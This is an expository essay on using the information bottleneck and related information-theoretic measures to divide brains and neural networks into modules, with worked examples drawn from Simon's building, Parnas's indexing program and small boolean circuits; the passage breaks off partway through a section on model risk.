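# The information bottleneck as a criterion for dividing brains and neural networks into modules

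## What does it mean to divide a system into modules and treat each as a black box?

A module is a part of a system whose pieces interact strongly with one another and weakly with everything else. Engineers build cars and computers out of modules so that one team can replace a part without understanding the others. Biologists and machine-learning researchers also look for modules in brains and in artificial neural networks, which are programs that are made of many simple numerical units and acquire their abilities by training on examples. Both are learned systems, meaning that their internal organisation came from training, or from evolution and learning, rather than from a designer's plan.

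People usually look for modules so they can treat each one as a black box, which means describing how its outputs depend on its inputs and ignoring what happens inside. (Integrated information theory, a mathematical theory of consciousness, defines the term formally and more strictly.) This is safe only if most of the detail inside the module makes no difference to the rest of the system. If a short summary of the module's state includes everything that does make a difference, an analyst can use the summary instead of the full state. This idea is several decades older than the information bottleneck, a method that makes it calculable by finding the shortest summary of one variable that keeps a required amount of information about another.

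### Rooms, cubicles and thermometers

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon asked why scientists can treat very complicated things as if they were elementary, as astronomers sometimes do with stars and biologists with cells. He answered that many systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that the interactions between their parts are weak, though not negligible, compared with the interactions within each part.

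His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, temperatures vary widely from cubicle to cubicle. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. A few days later, the whole building is at one temperature.

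A table of coefficients describes how heat flows between the cubicles. The entry r_ij is the rate at which heat flows between cubicles i and j per degree of temperature difference. If all the cubicles are the same size, the temperature T_i of cubicle i changes at the rate Σ_j r_ij (T_j − T_i). The coefficient is large for two cubicles on either side of a partition, small for two on either side of a room wall, and zero for two that do not touch. If the table lists the cubicles room by room, all the large coefficients fall into square blocks along its diagonal. A system is nearly decomposable when every entry outside the blocks is at most some small number ε.

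Suppose two rooms have two cubicles each, with a coefficient of 1 per hour across the partitions and 0.01 per hour across the one stretch of wall where the rooms meet. The cubicles start at 10 and 30 degrees in the first room, and at 14 and 18 in the second. After three hours the cubicles in each room agree to within a tenth of a degree, but the rooms are still 3.8 degrees apart, and that gap takes about 69 hours to halve. If both cubicles in the first room instead start at 20 degrees, which leaves the room's average unchanged, the second room's average after three hours changes by only about two hundredths of a degree. The first room's average temperature therefore describes its effect on the second room well enough.

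Ando and Simon (1961) had already worked out the general result in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*. They showed that a nearly decomposable system behaves like a set of fully independent subsystems combined with an aggregate system that has one variable for each subsystem. Each subsystem behaves independently in the short run and affects the others in the long run only through its aggregate variable. They had economics in mind, where the result justifies studying one market while ignoring its weak links to the rest.

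Near-decomposability is a strong property. Only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems have it, and the size of that fraction depends on how small ε must be, though Simon thought that nature contains a great many such systems. His economic example needed an exception for consumption, which has strong links to most other sectors. He also noticed that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and very specific interactions over long distances, so the parts of a brain that lie close together need not belong together. He left open the possibility that the world looks modular partly because the aspects of it that are not modular escape our understanding, which is a concern for anyone looking for modules in a brain.

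The building is also an easy case because a room left alone settles down, and physics dictates that its aggregate is the average temperature. A patch of brain tissue or part of a neural network computes instead of settling down, and what it passes on may be a complicated function of its state that nobody has written down.

### Systems that come without a specification

In engineered systems, somebody has written down the division into modules. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, the software engineer David Parnas (1972) compared two ways of dividing a small indexing program. The program takes lines of text, shifts each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and sorts all the resulting versions alphabetically. The conventional division makes each processing step a module: input, shifting, sorting, and output. Parnas preferred a criterion he called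 information hiding, under which each module hides one design decision from the other modules. For instance, only one module would depend on how the computer stores the lines.

If the programmers no longer want to keep all the lines in main memory, they must alter every module under the conventional division but only one under the information-hiding division. The two divisions also differ in their interfaces. A module's interface is the set of variables through which it and the rest of the system affect each other. The conventional modules share elaborate tables, while the information-hiding modules share little more than the names of functions and the types of their inputs. Parnas still found fault with his own design, because the interface of his shifting module specified the order in which it would deliver the shifted lines. No other module required a particular order, so the interface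 was adequate but revealed more than it needed to.

Parnas notes that the two divisions might yield the same running program. They are "two different ways of cutting up what may be the same object". The boundaries exist in the work assignments and the documentation, which a program does not need in order to run. A trained network consists only of what runs, a wiring diagram and a long list of parameters, the numbers that training adjusted. There is no record of design decisions behind it because nobody made any, and evolution did not leave one either. Parnas's criterion therefore cannot be applied to a learned system, whereas Simon's can, since it refers only to how strongly the variables act on one another.

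This is an open problem in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what algorithms trained networks have learned. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the field's reverse-engineering approach as decomposing the network into components, then finding out what each one does. The obvious components are neurons, single parameters and attention heads (the units in a language model that move information from one position in a text to another). According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), these often don't correspond to anything with a clear function. In October 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* still described the best way to decompose a network as not obvious.

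Philosophers of mind know the word "module" from Jerry Fodor, who used it more specifically for a mental system with most of nine features, including speed, automatic operation and a degree of innateness. A module in the sense used here need not be fast, automatic or innate. The feature closest to Simon's idea is informational encapsulation, which restricts what information a system can draw on from elsewhere in the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) treats this feature as more or less essential to Fodor's notion.

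### Measuring in bits what one part tells about another

Simon could look up the strength of every interaction in a table of heat coefficients, but no single coefficient covers neurons, words and muscle movements. Information theory provides a unit that applies to all of them because it depends only on probabilities. The definitions below are standard, and *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) gives most of them with proofs.

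The entropy of a variable X measures how uncertain its value is before anyone looks:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ 1/p(x), summed over the possible values x.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits. If X has entropy H(X), the best code for transmitting it uses, on average, at least H(X) bits and at most one bit more.

Mutual information is the drop in entropy that another variable brings about. Write H(X|Y) for the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for somebody who has seen Y. Then

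I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

If X is the toss of a fair coin and Y is a report of it that is wrong one time in ten, the report leaves 0.47 of the toss's 1 bit of uncertainty, so the mutual information I(X;Y) is 0.53 bits. Mutual information is symmetric. As *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) sets out, it is also never negative, and is zero only when the two variables are independent. Because it is an average, an alarm that sounds once in a thousand occasions, and so has an entropy of about 0.01 bits, can share no more than that with any other variable, however much depends on the alarm when it sounds.

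The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions over the same values:

D(f‖g) = Σ f(x) log₂ f(x)/g(x).

The divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes of f with a code designed for g. It is 0.53 bits for the nine-in-ten coin measured against a fair one, and 0.74 bits if the two are swapped, so unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on the order. The first figure equals the mutual information between the coin toss and its report because mutual information is the average divergence of a reader's probabilities after seeing the report from those before. Here, the report moves the reader's odds on the toss from even to nine to one.

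Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), is how much X and Y tell about each other once Z is known. It can be smaller or larger than I(X;Y). *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation in complex systems* (2008) attributes the decrease to redundancy, where Y and Z carry the same information about X, and the increase to synergy, where Y and Z carry information about X only in combination. As an example of synergy, suppose X and Y are independent fair coins and Z records whether they match. Then I(X;Y) is 0, but I(X;Y|Z) is 1 bit, because Z and either coin together determine the other coin. In these terms, Simon's claim about thermometers is that the conditional mutual information between a room's separate cubicle temperatures and what will happen in the other rooms is almost zero, given the room's average temperature and the present state of the other rooms.

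Processing X cannot add information about Y. If T is any function of X, even a partly random one, then I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). For example, if someone passes on the coin report and makes errors of their own one time in ten, the final listener has 0.32 bits of information about the toss instead of 0.53. Similarly, a description T of a part's state X cannot contain more information about the rest of the system than X does.

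A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps all the information the data contain about a chosen target. Grünwald and Vitányi's example is a run of tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses, 120 have exactly seven heads, and these 120 are equally likely whatever the bias is. So once we know the number of heads, the order of the tosses gives no further information about the bias, and a count with 11 possible values can replace the whole sequence. Separate counts of heads in the odd and even tosses would also be sufficient, but together they have 36 possible values, more than necessary. A sufficient statistic is minimal if one can compute it from every other sufficient statistic, and the plain count is minimal. In these terms, the interface of Parnas's overspecified shifting module was sufficient but not minimal.

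A summary is sufficient only for a particular target. The number of heads in a series of coin tosses is sufficient for estimating the coin's bias, but it gives only a probability for the result of the last toss. Similarly, a summary of a part of a brain may be sufficient for one downstream region but omit information that another region depends on.

### Observing and intervening

All of these quantities are calculated from how often values occur together, so they can show that two variables depend on each other but not why. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, do(X=x) stands for an intervention. *Directed Information* (2026) defines this as replacing whatever normally sets X with the fixed value x and leaving every other mechanism in the system unchanged.

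*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (Sargsyan, 2026) uses a very small example in which a hidden cause U sets both X and Y to its own value, and X has no influence on Y. If U is a fair coin, observing X=1 makes it certain that Y=1, so P(Y=1 | X=1) is 1. Forcing X to 1 cuts its tie to U and leaves Y a fair coin, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is ½.

Mutual information calculated from recordings alone can suggest a causal connection that doesn't exist or miss one that does. In *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, Ay and Polani (2006) defined a measure of information flow that has the same form as mutual information but replaces observations with interventions. They tried it on four variables. W is a fair coin, X and Y each copy W, and Z is 1 if X and Y differ and 0 if they agree. X and Y share 1 bit of mutual information, but the flow from X to Y is zero. Without intervention, Z is always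 0, so it shares no information with W. But if an experimenter holds Y fixed, every change in W passes through X and changes Z, so the flow from W to Z is 1 bit.

Interventions are the better tool for finding which parts act on which, but they have a difficulty of their own, as another of Ay and Polani's examples shows. In one version of the system, Z always copies X. In the other, Z copies X when X and Y agree and picks at random when they differ, but they never differ in normal running. No recording of the undisturbed systems could distinguish the two versions. When the experimenter controls Y, however, the flow from X to Z is 1 bit in the first version and 0.31 bits in the second. The measure depends on what Z does in situations that the system never gets into by itself. Somebody who plans to replace a part or run the system under new conditions needs that information, but it may be irrelevant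 to somebody who wants a compact description of what the system ordinarily does.

### What to keep, and where to cut

Discussions of modularity often conflate two problems that call for different methods. The first is to find the summary of a given part's state that the rest of the system needs. Here X is the state of the part, Y is whatever in the rest of the system depends on it, and T is the unknown summary. The second problem is to find the parts themselves by choosing a partition, which assigns each of the system's variables to exactly one group. Ten variables can be partitioned in 115,975 ways, and a hundred neurons can be split into just two groups in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways.

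Simon and Parnas both started with the second problem already solved, Simon because his building has walls and Parnas because the programmer decides where the boundaries go. The choice of boundary matters. If we divide the same two rooms wrongly, putting one cubicle from each room in one part and the remaining two in the other, every strong interaction in the building crosses the boundary. For most of the time the building takes to reach an even temperature, the two cubicles in each part have different temperatures, and each directly affects its neighbour across the partition, so the shortest adequate summary of either part is the full list of its temperatures.

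## How does the information bottleneck find what the rest of the system needs to know?

Suppose the boundary is already in place. Only the first problem then remains, which is to find a short summary T of the subsystem's state X that keeps the information X carries about Y, the state of everything else. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) described a general way to do this in *The information bottleneck method*.

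Tishby, Pereira and Bialek started from a gap in rate–distortion theory, the theory of compression that discards detail. It requires an engineer to supply a distortion function, which scores how bad it is to represent one signal by another. For speech, nobody knows the right function. A transcript takes far fewer bits than the sound wave and keeps the words, but it loses the speaker's voice, and whether that is a loss depends on the purpose. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek instead defined relevance using a second variable, Y. The relevant part of the sound is whatever helps to predict Y, which could be the transcript or the speaker's name. When the signal is the activity of a subsystem and Y is the rest of the system, nobody has to decide in advance which features of the subsystem matter.

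### The objective

T need not be a fixed function of X. An encoder, p(t|x), gives the probability that the summary takes the value t when the subsystem is in state x. Because the encoder depends on X alone, T can carry information about Y only by way of X. I(X;T) is the number of bits the summary spends on describing X, and I(T;Y) is the number of bits it keeps about Y. The best encoder is the one that minimises

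I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The number β is the most extra bits about X that the summary should keep to gain one more bit about Y. A higher β therefore gives a more detailed summary. Shamir, Sabato and Tishby note in *Learning and Generalization with the Information Bottleneck* that an empty summary is always optimal when β is 1 or less, because I(T;Y) can never exceed I(X;T).

The method penalizes I(X;T), the information that the summary T carries about X, rather than the entropy of T. If T is a coin toss unrelated to X, its entropy is 1 bit but I(X;T) is zero. The method can therefore reduce I(X;T) by adding noise to a summary as well as by merging states.

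Suppose X is three independent fair bits, and Y is a single bit that equals their majority with probability 0.9 and the opposite value otherwise. Then I(X;Y) is 0.531 bits, and no summary of X can keep more information about Y than that.

| Summary T | Bits spent, I(X;T) | Bits kept, I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The first bit | 1 | 0.119 |
| The first two bits | 2 | 0.266 |
| The number of ones | 1.811 | 0.531 |
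| The majority | 1 | 0.531 |
| All three bits | 3 | 0.531 |

The first bit and the majority each take one bit to record, but the majority keeps more than four times as much information about Y. The first bit matches the majority only three times in four, and so matches Y only seven times in ten. Recording only some of the subsystem's variables can therefore be a poor way to summarise it.

### Three equations and an algorithm

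The number of possible encoders is infinite, so nobody can list them in a table. Tishby and colleagues proved that the best one must satisfy three equations at once:

p(t|x) = [p(t) / Z(x,β)] · 2^(−β D(p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)))

p(t) = Σ_x p(x) p(t|x)

p(y|t) = Σ_x p(y|x) p(x|t)

The last two equations give the overall frequency of each summary value t and the probabilities for Y that somebody who knows only t should hold. The top equation assigns states to summary values. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so a state x is likely to get the value t if t is common and if the prediction of Y from t is close to the prediction from x itself. Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The divergence serves as the distortion function. It follows from the objective, so nobody has to choose it.

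Each equation depends on the solutions to the others, which suggests an iterative algorithm. The algorithm starts with any encoder, uses it to calculate p(t) and p(y|t), puts those into the top equation to get a new encoder, and repeats.

In the three-bit example with β = 2, the algorithm can start from a bad guess in which T copies the first bit. This T matches Y with probability 0.7. The top equation depends on x only through p(y|x), which is the same for every x with the same majority. After one round, the encoder therefore depends only on the majority of X, and T differs from that majority 20.5 percent of the time. Further rounds reduce the error to 16.2, 12.6 and 9.9 percent, and it settles at 5.4 percent. The final T carries 0.70 bits of information about X and 0.41 bits about Y.

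Removing the remaining errors would make the trade-off worse. A perfect report of the majority would require another 0.30 bits and add 0.12 bits about Y, which count for only 0.25 when weighted by the current β. At β = 5, the optimal summary misreports the majority about once in 6,500 times.

If T is instead unrelated to X at the start, every value of T yields the same prediction, and the algorithm stays where it started. Tishby and colleagues proved that the rounds converge, but not that they reach the best answer. In larger problems, the algorithm can settle on a mediocre one.

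The difficulty probably lies in the problem itself, not only in the algorithm. Bruno and Vaccaro (2026), in *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard*, proved that a fast method for computing the optimum in every case would also solve a large class of problems for which most computer scientists think no fast method exists. They did this by converting a known hard problem, finding a group of k mutually connected points in a graph, into a bottleneck problem. If most computer scientists are right, no fast method can even guarantee an answer within an error slightly smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of states of X. That error is very small when n is large, so the theorem does not rule out fast, rougher approximations that would be good enough for most purposes. It also concerns the worst case, and the bottleneck problem for a brain or a network may be much easier.

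### The information curve

The information curve plots the highest achievable I(T;Y) for each value of I(X;T). It rises from zero and gradually flattens out at I(X;Y). Its slope at any point is 1/β, so raising β moves the solution along the curve to where T keeps more detail about X, but each extra bit adds less information about Y.

The majority example has an exact formula because it is one of the few cases that Bruno and Vaccaro list as solved. The curve starts with a slope of 0.64, so the best summary keeps no information until β exceeds 1/0.64, or about 1.56. A half-bit summary reports the majority with an 11 percent error rate and keeps 0.303 bits about Y. Using the other half-bit adds 0.228 bits.

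The curve changes shape if Y always equals the majority. Whenever Y is an exact function of X, the curve is a straight line with slope 1 up to the entropy of Y and flat after that. Armstrong (2026) explains in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* that the best summary is then empty for β below 1 and complete for β above 1, while at exactly 1 every point on the slope is equally good. Adjusting β therefore can't single out an intermediate summary. This makes the method awkward to apply to trained networks, many of which compute exact functions.

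### What the summary becomes when nothing may be lost

Suppose the summary must keep all of I(X;Y) while carrying as little information about X as possible. The encoder can then give two states x and x′ the same value of t only if p(y|x) and p(y|x′) are identical, since otherwise merging them would lose information about Y. It must also merge every pair for which these distributions are identical, to avoid carrying unnecessary information about X. In the example, the eight states of X fall into two groups of four, those with a majority of ones and those with a majority of zeros.

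Shamir and colleagues proved that the solutions to this strict version of the problem are exactly the minimal sufficient statistics. The ordinary objective approaches the same result as β goes to infinity. Lower values of β give approximate minimal sufficient statistics, which exist for any joint distribution of X and Y. Classical sufficient statistics, by contrast, must grow in size with the sample unless the distribution belongs to the exponential family.

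Armstrong showed that if Z is any sufficient statistic of X, replacing X with Z leaves the whole information curve unchanged, and an encoder that uses finer detail than Z wastes exactly I(X;T|Z) bits. In the example, an encoder that keeps the number of ones wastes 0.811 bits by distinguishing two ones from three, which makes no difference to Y. An analyst who already knows a sufficient statistic can therefore run the algorithm on its few values instead of on the full list of states. Armstrong's equalities require exact sufficiency, however, and are not guaranteed for a statistic that is only nearly sufficient.

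Other people had reached the same grouping in different ways. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, showed that it coincides with causal states, their term for groups of inputs that make the same predictions about the output. It also matches a construction that the philosopher Wesley Salmon had used to explain causation. Shalizi and Crutchfield preferred causal states for describing the structure of a natural process, because there the analyst cannot choose to discard predictive information. The bottleneck gives up 1/β bits of prediction for each bit of description saved, and they called both the linear trade and the choice of β ad hoc.

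They have a point, but exact grouping also has a problem with learned systems, because two states of a brain region will almost never lead to precisely the same probabilities for the rest of the brain. Exact grouping would then merge no states, and the summary would be the full state. Some tolerance for differences is unavoidable, and β at least makes it explicit.

### Few bits or few numbers

People who want to replace a brain region or a network layer with something simpler often want a short list of numbers, which is not the same as a small number of bits. Schmitt, Koch-Janusz and colleagues (2023), in *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems*, point out that a single real number can in principle hold any amount of information in its decimals. Conversely, a summary can contain very few bits and still need many possible values, because each value may give only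 a little information about X.

The number of values the optimal summary needs is only partly known. According to *An Alphabet-Size Bound for the Information Bottleneck Function* (2026), one more than the number of states of X is always enough, but this bound is very large when X is the state of a hundred neurons. Neural networks sometimes come close to the optimal curve with far fewer values. The paper therefore looks for a bound that depends on Y instead, by replacing X with a compressed version whose curve is almost the same.

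The relation between bits and numbers is clearest when X and Y are jointly Gaussian, meaning that each variable and every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, solved this case exactly. The best summary has the form

T = AX + ξ,

where A is a matrix whose rows are weighted sums of the variables in X, and ξ is random noise that is independent of X. The noise is what limits the number of bits, since an exact copy of a continuous variable would cost infinitely many.

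The weights come from comparing how much X varies overall with how much it still varies once Y is known. If Σ_x and Σ_x|y are the matrices that describe these two amounts of variation, the useful directions are the left eigenvectors of Σ_x|y Σ_x⁻¹. Each has an eigenvalue λ between 0 and 1. A λ near 0 means that Y almost fixes the value of X in that direction, and a λ of 1 means that Y tells nothing about it. A direction enters the summary only when β passes the critical value

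β = 1 / (1 − λ).

Suppose X consists of two independent numbers whose correlations with their counterparts in Y are 0.9 and 0.5. Their values of λ are 0.19 and 0.75, so the critical values of β are about 1.23 and 4. Below 1.23, the best summary is empty. Between 1.23 and 4, it is a single number, a noisy copy of the better-correlated variable, and the noise falls as β rises. When the second number enters at 4, the first already carries 1.84 bits. The number of bits grows smoothly with β, but the number of dimensions jumps from zero to one at 1.23 and from one to two at 4.

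When the dependence is weaker, β must be larger before the best summary keeps any information. In a case that Chechik and colleagues plotted, λ is 0.95 and the critical value of β is 20, so the best summary is still empty at β = 15. The bottleneck finds the same directions as canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method from the 1930s for relating two sets of variables, but adds a rule for how many directions to keep and how precisely to record each.

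The solution selects a subspace, a set of directions in the space of all possible states, and each direction can combine many of the original variables. For example, a one-number summary of a hundred neurons may be a weighted sum of all hundred. The Gaussian case is also special because all dependence is linear. In the majority example, by contrast, any weighted sum of the bits that keeps all the information about Y also keeps distinctions that are irrelevant to Y, and a threshold is needed to remove them.

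### Choosing variables by what they predict

Y can be any variable. In the dynamic version of the method, X is a system's present state and Y is its state some time later, so the relevant features are those that help predict the future. *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (2025) used the same step-by-step solution to study how, in the Gaussian case, to divide the available bits among a signal's features when the aim is to predict the signal. *Predictive information in a sensory population* (2013), a study of the retina, also drew on that solution.

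Schmitt and colleagues began with the harder task of finding a summary, a rule for how the summary changes over time, and a way to turn the result back into a prediction of the full state. Choosing all three together is usually infeasible. But if mutual information measures the quality of the prediction, further processing of the summary can never improve the prediction, so one can find the best summary first and choose the other two later.

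They then proved that, for a system without memory in a statistical steady state, the first feature to enter as β rises is approximately the one that changes most slowly, provided the others fade fast enough. In Simon's building, if small random gains and losses of heat kept the temperatures moving, the first features to enter would be combinations of room averages rather than the temperature of any single cubicle. The bottleneck can find these features from a record of temperatures alone, without the table of heat coefficients that Simon needed.

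The simplest test was a simulated particle in a landscape with two large valleys, each split into two small ones. When random jostling was weak, the particle rarely left its small valley. A summary with two values kept about 1 bit of information about the future, one with four values kept about 2 bits, and further values added almost nothing. When the jostling was strong, the particle's position soon stopped indicating which small valley it had been in, and two values were nearly as good as four. The amount of relevant detail therefore depends on the jostling as well as the landscape. It also depends on how far ahead one wants to predict, because information about the present state decays with time.

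The method also worked on messier data. Schmitt and colleagues used neural networks to approximate the bottleneck on microscope videos of ten colonies of cyanobacteria, whose fluorescence rises and falls with an internal daily clock, without knowing how the experimenters had prepared the colonies. Two numbers kept nearly all the predictive information, and together they traced loops. The size of a colony's loop matched how well its bacteria's clocks were synchronised. The experimenters then revealed that they had used the chemical theophylline to alter the production of clock proteins by different amounts in different colonies. The degree of synchronisation followed the theophylline concentration.

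A summary that predicts well can still be inconvenient to work with. For a driven wave equation whose motion follows the surface of a doughnut, using more than two numbers in the summary added no information. But a two-number summary had to cut the surface open, so its values jumped suddenly. The summary needed four numbers to follow simple linear equations, two more than it needed to hold the information.

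A good summary may also lack some of the information needed to update itself. In a two-valley version of the particle simulation, past values helped more in predicting the next value of a four-valued summary than of a two-valued one, even though the underlying system had no memory. *Dynamics Aware Past-Future Information Bottleneck* (2026) describes a related conflict in the Gaussian case. The best map from a system's past to its future may not correspond to any system, of any size, that carries a state forward in time, and forcing it into that form discards some of the predictive information. Anyone who wants to run a summary in place of a subsystem has to check separately whether the summary contains what it needs to update itself.

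### A bottleneck on every component

An ordinary bottleneck mixes all of X's variables before it compresses them. It gives the shortest summary but does not show which variables the information came from. Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *The Distributed Information Bottleneck reveals the explanatory structure of complex systems*, addressed this by compressing each component X_i separately into its own summary U_i. All the U_i together then serve to predict Y, and the quantity to minimise is

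β Σ_i I(U_i;X_i) − I(U_1,…,U_n;Y).

In this version β multiplies the cost, so a larger β means stronger compression.

In the majority example, each input bit now has to pass through its own bottleneck before the votes can be counted, so keeping the full 0.531 bits about Y requires transmitting all 3 input bits instead of 1 bit. In return, the separate bottlenecks show where the information is. Here they would show that the three bits matter equally.

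Murphy and Bassett tried the method on a circuit with ten binary inputs and one binary output, connected by AND, OR and XOR gates (an XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ). They trained a neural network to predict the output from the ten compressed inputs, gradually tightening the compression during training. The network dropped inputs 4 and 5 first. Later it used only inputs 3, 6, 8, 9 and 10 for a while, and in the end only input 3, whose signal passes through the fewest gates to reach the output.

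A circuit this small has only 1,024 subsets of inputs, so they could check the result by calculating how much information each subset carries about the output. Every subset the method had selected was the most informative of its size. Murphy and Bassett (2024), in *Information decomposition in complex systems via machine learning*, repeated the analysis with better estimates of the information. A single sweep then found more than half of the most informative subsets, and inputs with identical roles in the circuit received nearly identical compression.

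Input 10 feeds an XOR gate, whose inputs are usually informative only in combination. But the other signal into this gate is 1 more than half the time, so input 10 is informative by itself. The method found this from examples of inputs and outputs, without the wiring diagram.

An exhaustive check is impossible for larger systems. In the 2024 paper, Murphy and Bassett also predicted where a simulated glass would suddenly rearrange under strain, using 100 measurements of how densely particles were packed around a point. For glass that had cooled slowly, the most useful single bit of information gave 71.8 percent accuracy. The method assembled that bit from fractions of several measurements. Twenty bits gave 91.3 percent accuracy, about as good as a standard classifier that used all the measurements in full. Most of those bits came from measurements close to the point.

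This version comes closer to identifying an interface, because it shows which of a subsystem's variables matter outside it and roughly how much. Like the others, it requires someone to choose the subsystem first.

### What the analyst has to supply

The method starts from the joint distribution of X and Y. We can write this distribution down for three bits and a noisy majority, but for a brain or a network, an analyst must estimate it from a limited number of observations. A group of a hundred neurons that are each on or off has about 10³⁰ states, nearly all of which will never be observed. But Shamir and colleagues showed that, for a summary T fixed in advance, the error in the estimates of I(X;T) and I(T;Y) depends mainly on how many values T has and does not depend on the number of states of X. Searching for the best summary in the same data is riskier, and some of their guarantees for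 that case weaken as the number of states of X grows. Summaries with fewer values are safer in both cases.

The analyst also chooses whether to estimate p(y|x) from passive recordings or from interventions. With recordings, the summary will also keep information about any common cause of X and Y.

Above all, someone has to specify X and Y. If we move the third bit in the earlier example across the boundary, the subsystem becomes the first two bits, and the rest of the system becomes the third bit together with Y. The method works just as well as before. When the first two bits agree, they determine the majority, and when they disagree, the third bit does, so the minimal sufficient summary is the number of ones among the first two. This summary has three possible values and takes 1.5 bits, compared with 1 bit for the majority at the old boundary, even though the subsystem is smaller. It also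 keeps a different amount of information, 0.412 bits, about a different target. Each summary is the best one for its own boundary, but the objective doesn't rank the boundaries.

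## How can an information measure choose where the boundary goes?

The obvious rule is to cut a system where the least information crosses. Polani, Dauscher and Uthmann, in *On a Quantitative Measure for Modularity Based on Information Theory*, tested this rule on four variables, each either 0 or 1. At every step, each variable becomes 1 with a probability equal to a weighted average of all four current values. The weights are large between variables 1 and 2 and between variables 3 and 4, and a number c between 0 and 1 sets how strongly the two pairs influence each other.

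Polani and colleagues simulated the system 100,000 times and recorded the states in which it came to rest. When c is 0, the two pairs share no information, but wrongly grouping 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 gives two groups that share 2 bits. When c is 1, all four variables usually end up equal, so the groups share about 1 bit under either grouping, and no division is better than another. They suggest that a pair has lost its identity as a module once it shares more information with the outside than its two members share with each other.

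### Adding up what crosses

Mutual information compares only two groups, while a partition may have many. Multi-information covers any number. For a system with state X and a partition π into groups B, it is

I_π(X) = Σ_B H(X_B) − H(X).

This measure is the number of extra bits needed to describe the groups separately rather than together. It is zero when the groups are independent, and for two groups it equals their mutual information.

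Multi-information describes a snapshot. To capture what the groups do to one another over time, write X′ for the system's next state. The stochastic interaction of a partition is

I_π(X′|X) = Σ_B H(X′_B|X_B) − H(X′|X).

The sum adds up the uncertainty about each group's next state given only that group's present state. The last term is the uncertainty that remains given the present state of the whole system. The difference is the uncertainty added by ignoring everything that connects the groups.

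Kolchinsky and Rocha (2011), in *Prediction and Modularity in Dynamical Systems*, calculated this for a network of four nodes that are each on or off. Node 1 is on if node 1 or node 2 was on at the previous step, and node 2 is on if both were. Node 3 takes the majority state of nodes 2, 3 and 4 at the previous step, and node 4 is on if node 3 or node 4 was on. All 16 starting states are equally likely.

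The pair 1, 2 and the pair 3, 4 are connected only through node 2's vote in the majority that sets node 3. That vote matters only when nodes 3 and 4 disagree, which happens half the time, and it then decides one bit. The partition 12/34 therefore loses 0.50 bits. Separating node 1 from the rest, written 1/234, loses 1.00 bits, because node 1 depends on node 2 half the time and node 2 depends on node 1 half the time. *Prediction and Modularity in Dynamical Systems* lists 15 partitions, including the mismatched pairs 13/24, which lose 2.16 bits, and four separate nodes, which lose 2.31.

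So far the rule works, since 12/34 is the division most people would draw after looking at the wiring. But the list also includes the undivided whole, 1234, which scores 0.

### Why the cheapest cut is no cut

The measure is 0 for the undivided whole in every system, because there is no boundary for information to cross. Dividing a group further never lowers the measure. Splitting 12/34 into 12/3/4 adds 0.81 bits, and splitting that into four separate nodes adds another 1.00. Minimizing the measure therefore always selects the whole, or at best produces a tie between the whole and a division into completely independent parts. Multi-information has the same problem.

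Forbidding the undivided whole does not help much. Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2017) point out in *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory* that the minimum then always falls on a partition into two groups. A system with five clear modules would therefore be divided into only two. The rule also tends to split off single variables, since an on/off variable can't share more than 1 bit with anything.

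Earlier researchers dealt with this by dividing the information lost in a split by a normalising factor. The second version of integrated information theory, for example, divided it by the entropy of the group with the least entropy. Kolchinsky and Rocha called the derivation and justification of such factors ad hoc, and the choice of factor can change which split is best. Suppose that in a system of eight on/off variables, with all states equally likely, splitting off one variable loses 0.3 bits and cutting the system in half loses 0.5 bits. Dividing by the smaller group's entropy gives 0.3 for the single variable and 0.125 for the halves, so cutting the system in half is better. Dividing by the number of groups minus one leaves the values at 0.3 and 0.5, so splitting off the single variable is better.

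*Info-Clustering* (Chan, Al-Bashabsheh and colleagues, 2016) does give a reason for that last divisor, k − 1. If k groups all share the same γ bits, the sum of their entropies counts those bits k times, and the entropy of the whole counts them once. The multi-information is the difference, (k − 1)γ, so dividing it by k − 1 recovers γ. For the four-node network, this divisor selects 12/34, whose value of 0.50 is lower than the 0.66 for 12/3/4.

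Chan and colleagues still had to exclude the undivided whole by definition. Their method also produces a hierarchy instead of a single partition. In their example, variables 1, 2 and 3 share one bit, variables 1 and 2 share a further bit, variables 4 and 5 share a different bit, and variable 6 is independent of the others. If the variables in a cluster must share more than 0 bits, the clusters are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}. If they must share more than 1 bit, only {1, 2} remains. The researcher has to choose this threshold, much like β in the information bottleneck.

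### Charging for what a model has to learn

Kolchinsky and Rocha instead asked which partition would give the best predictions when someone has to learn the system's behaviour from N observed transitions. Each partition defines a model that predicts every group from its own past. Larger groups let the model include more interactions but also give it more parameters to estimate from the same data.

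The risk of a model is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of the next state and the model's predictions Q after N observations:

r = D( P(X′|X) ‖ Π_B Q(X′_B|X_B) ).

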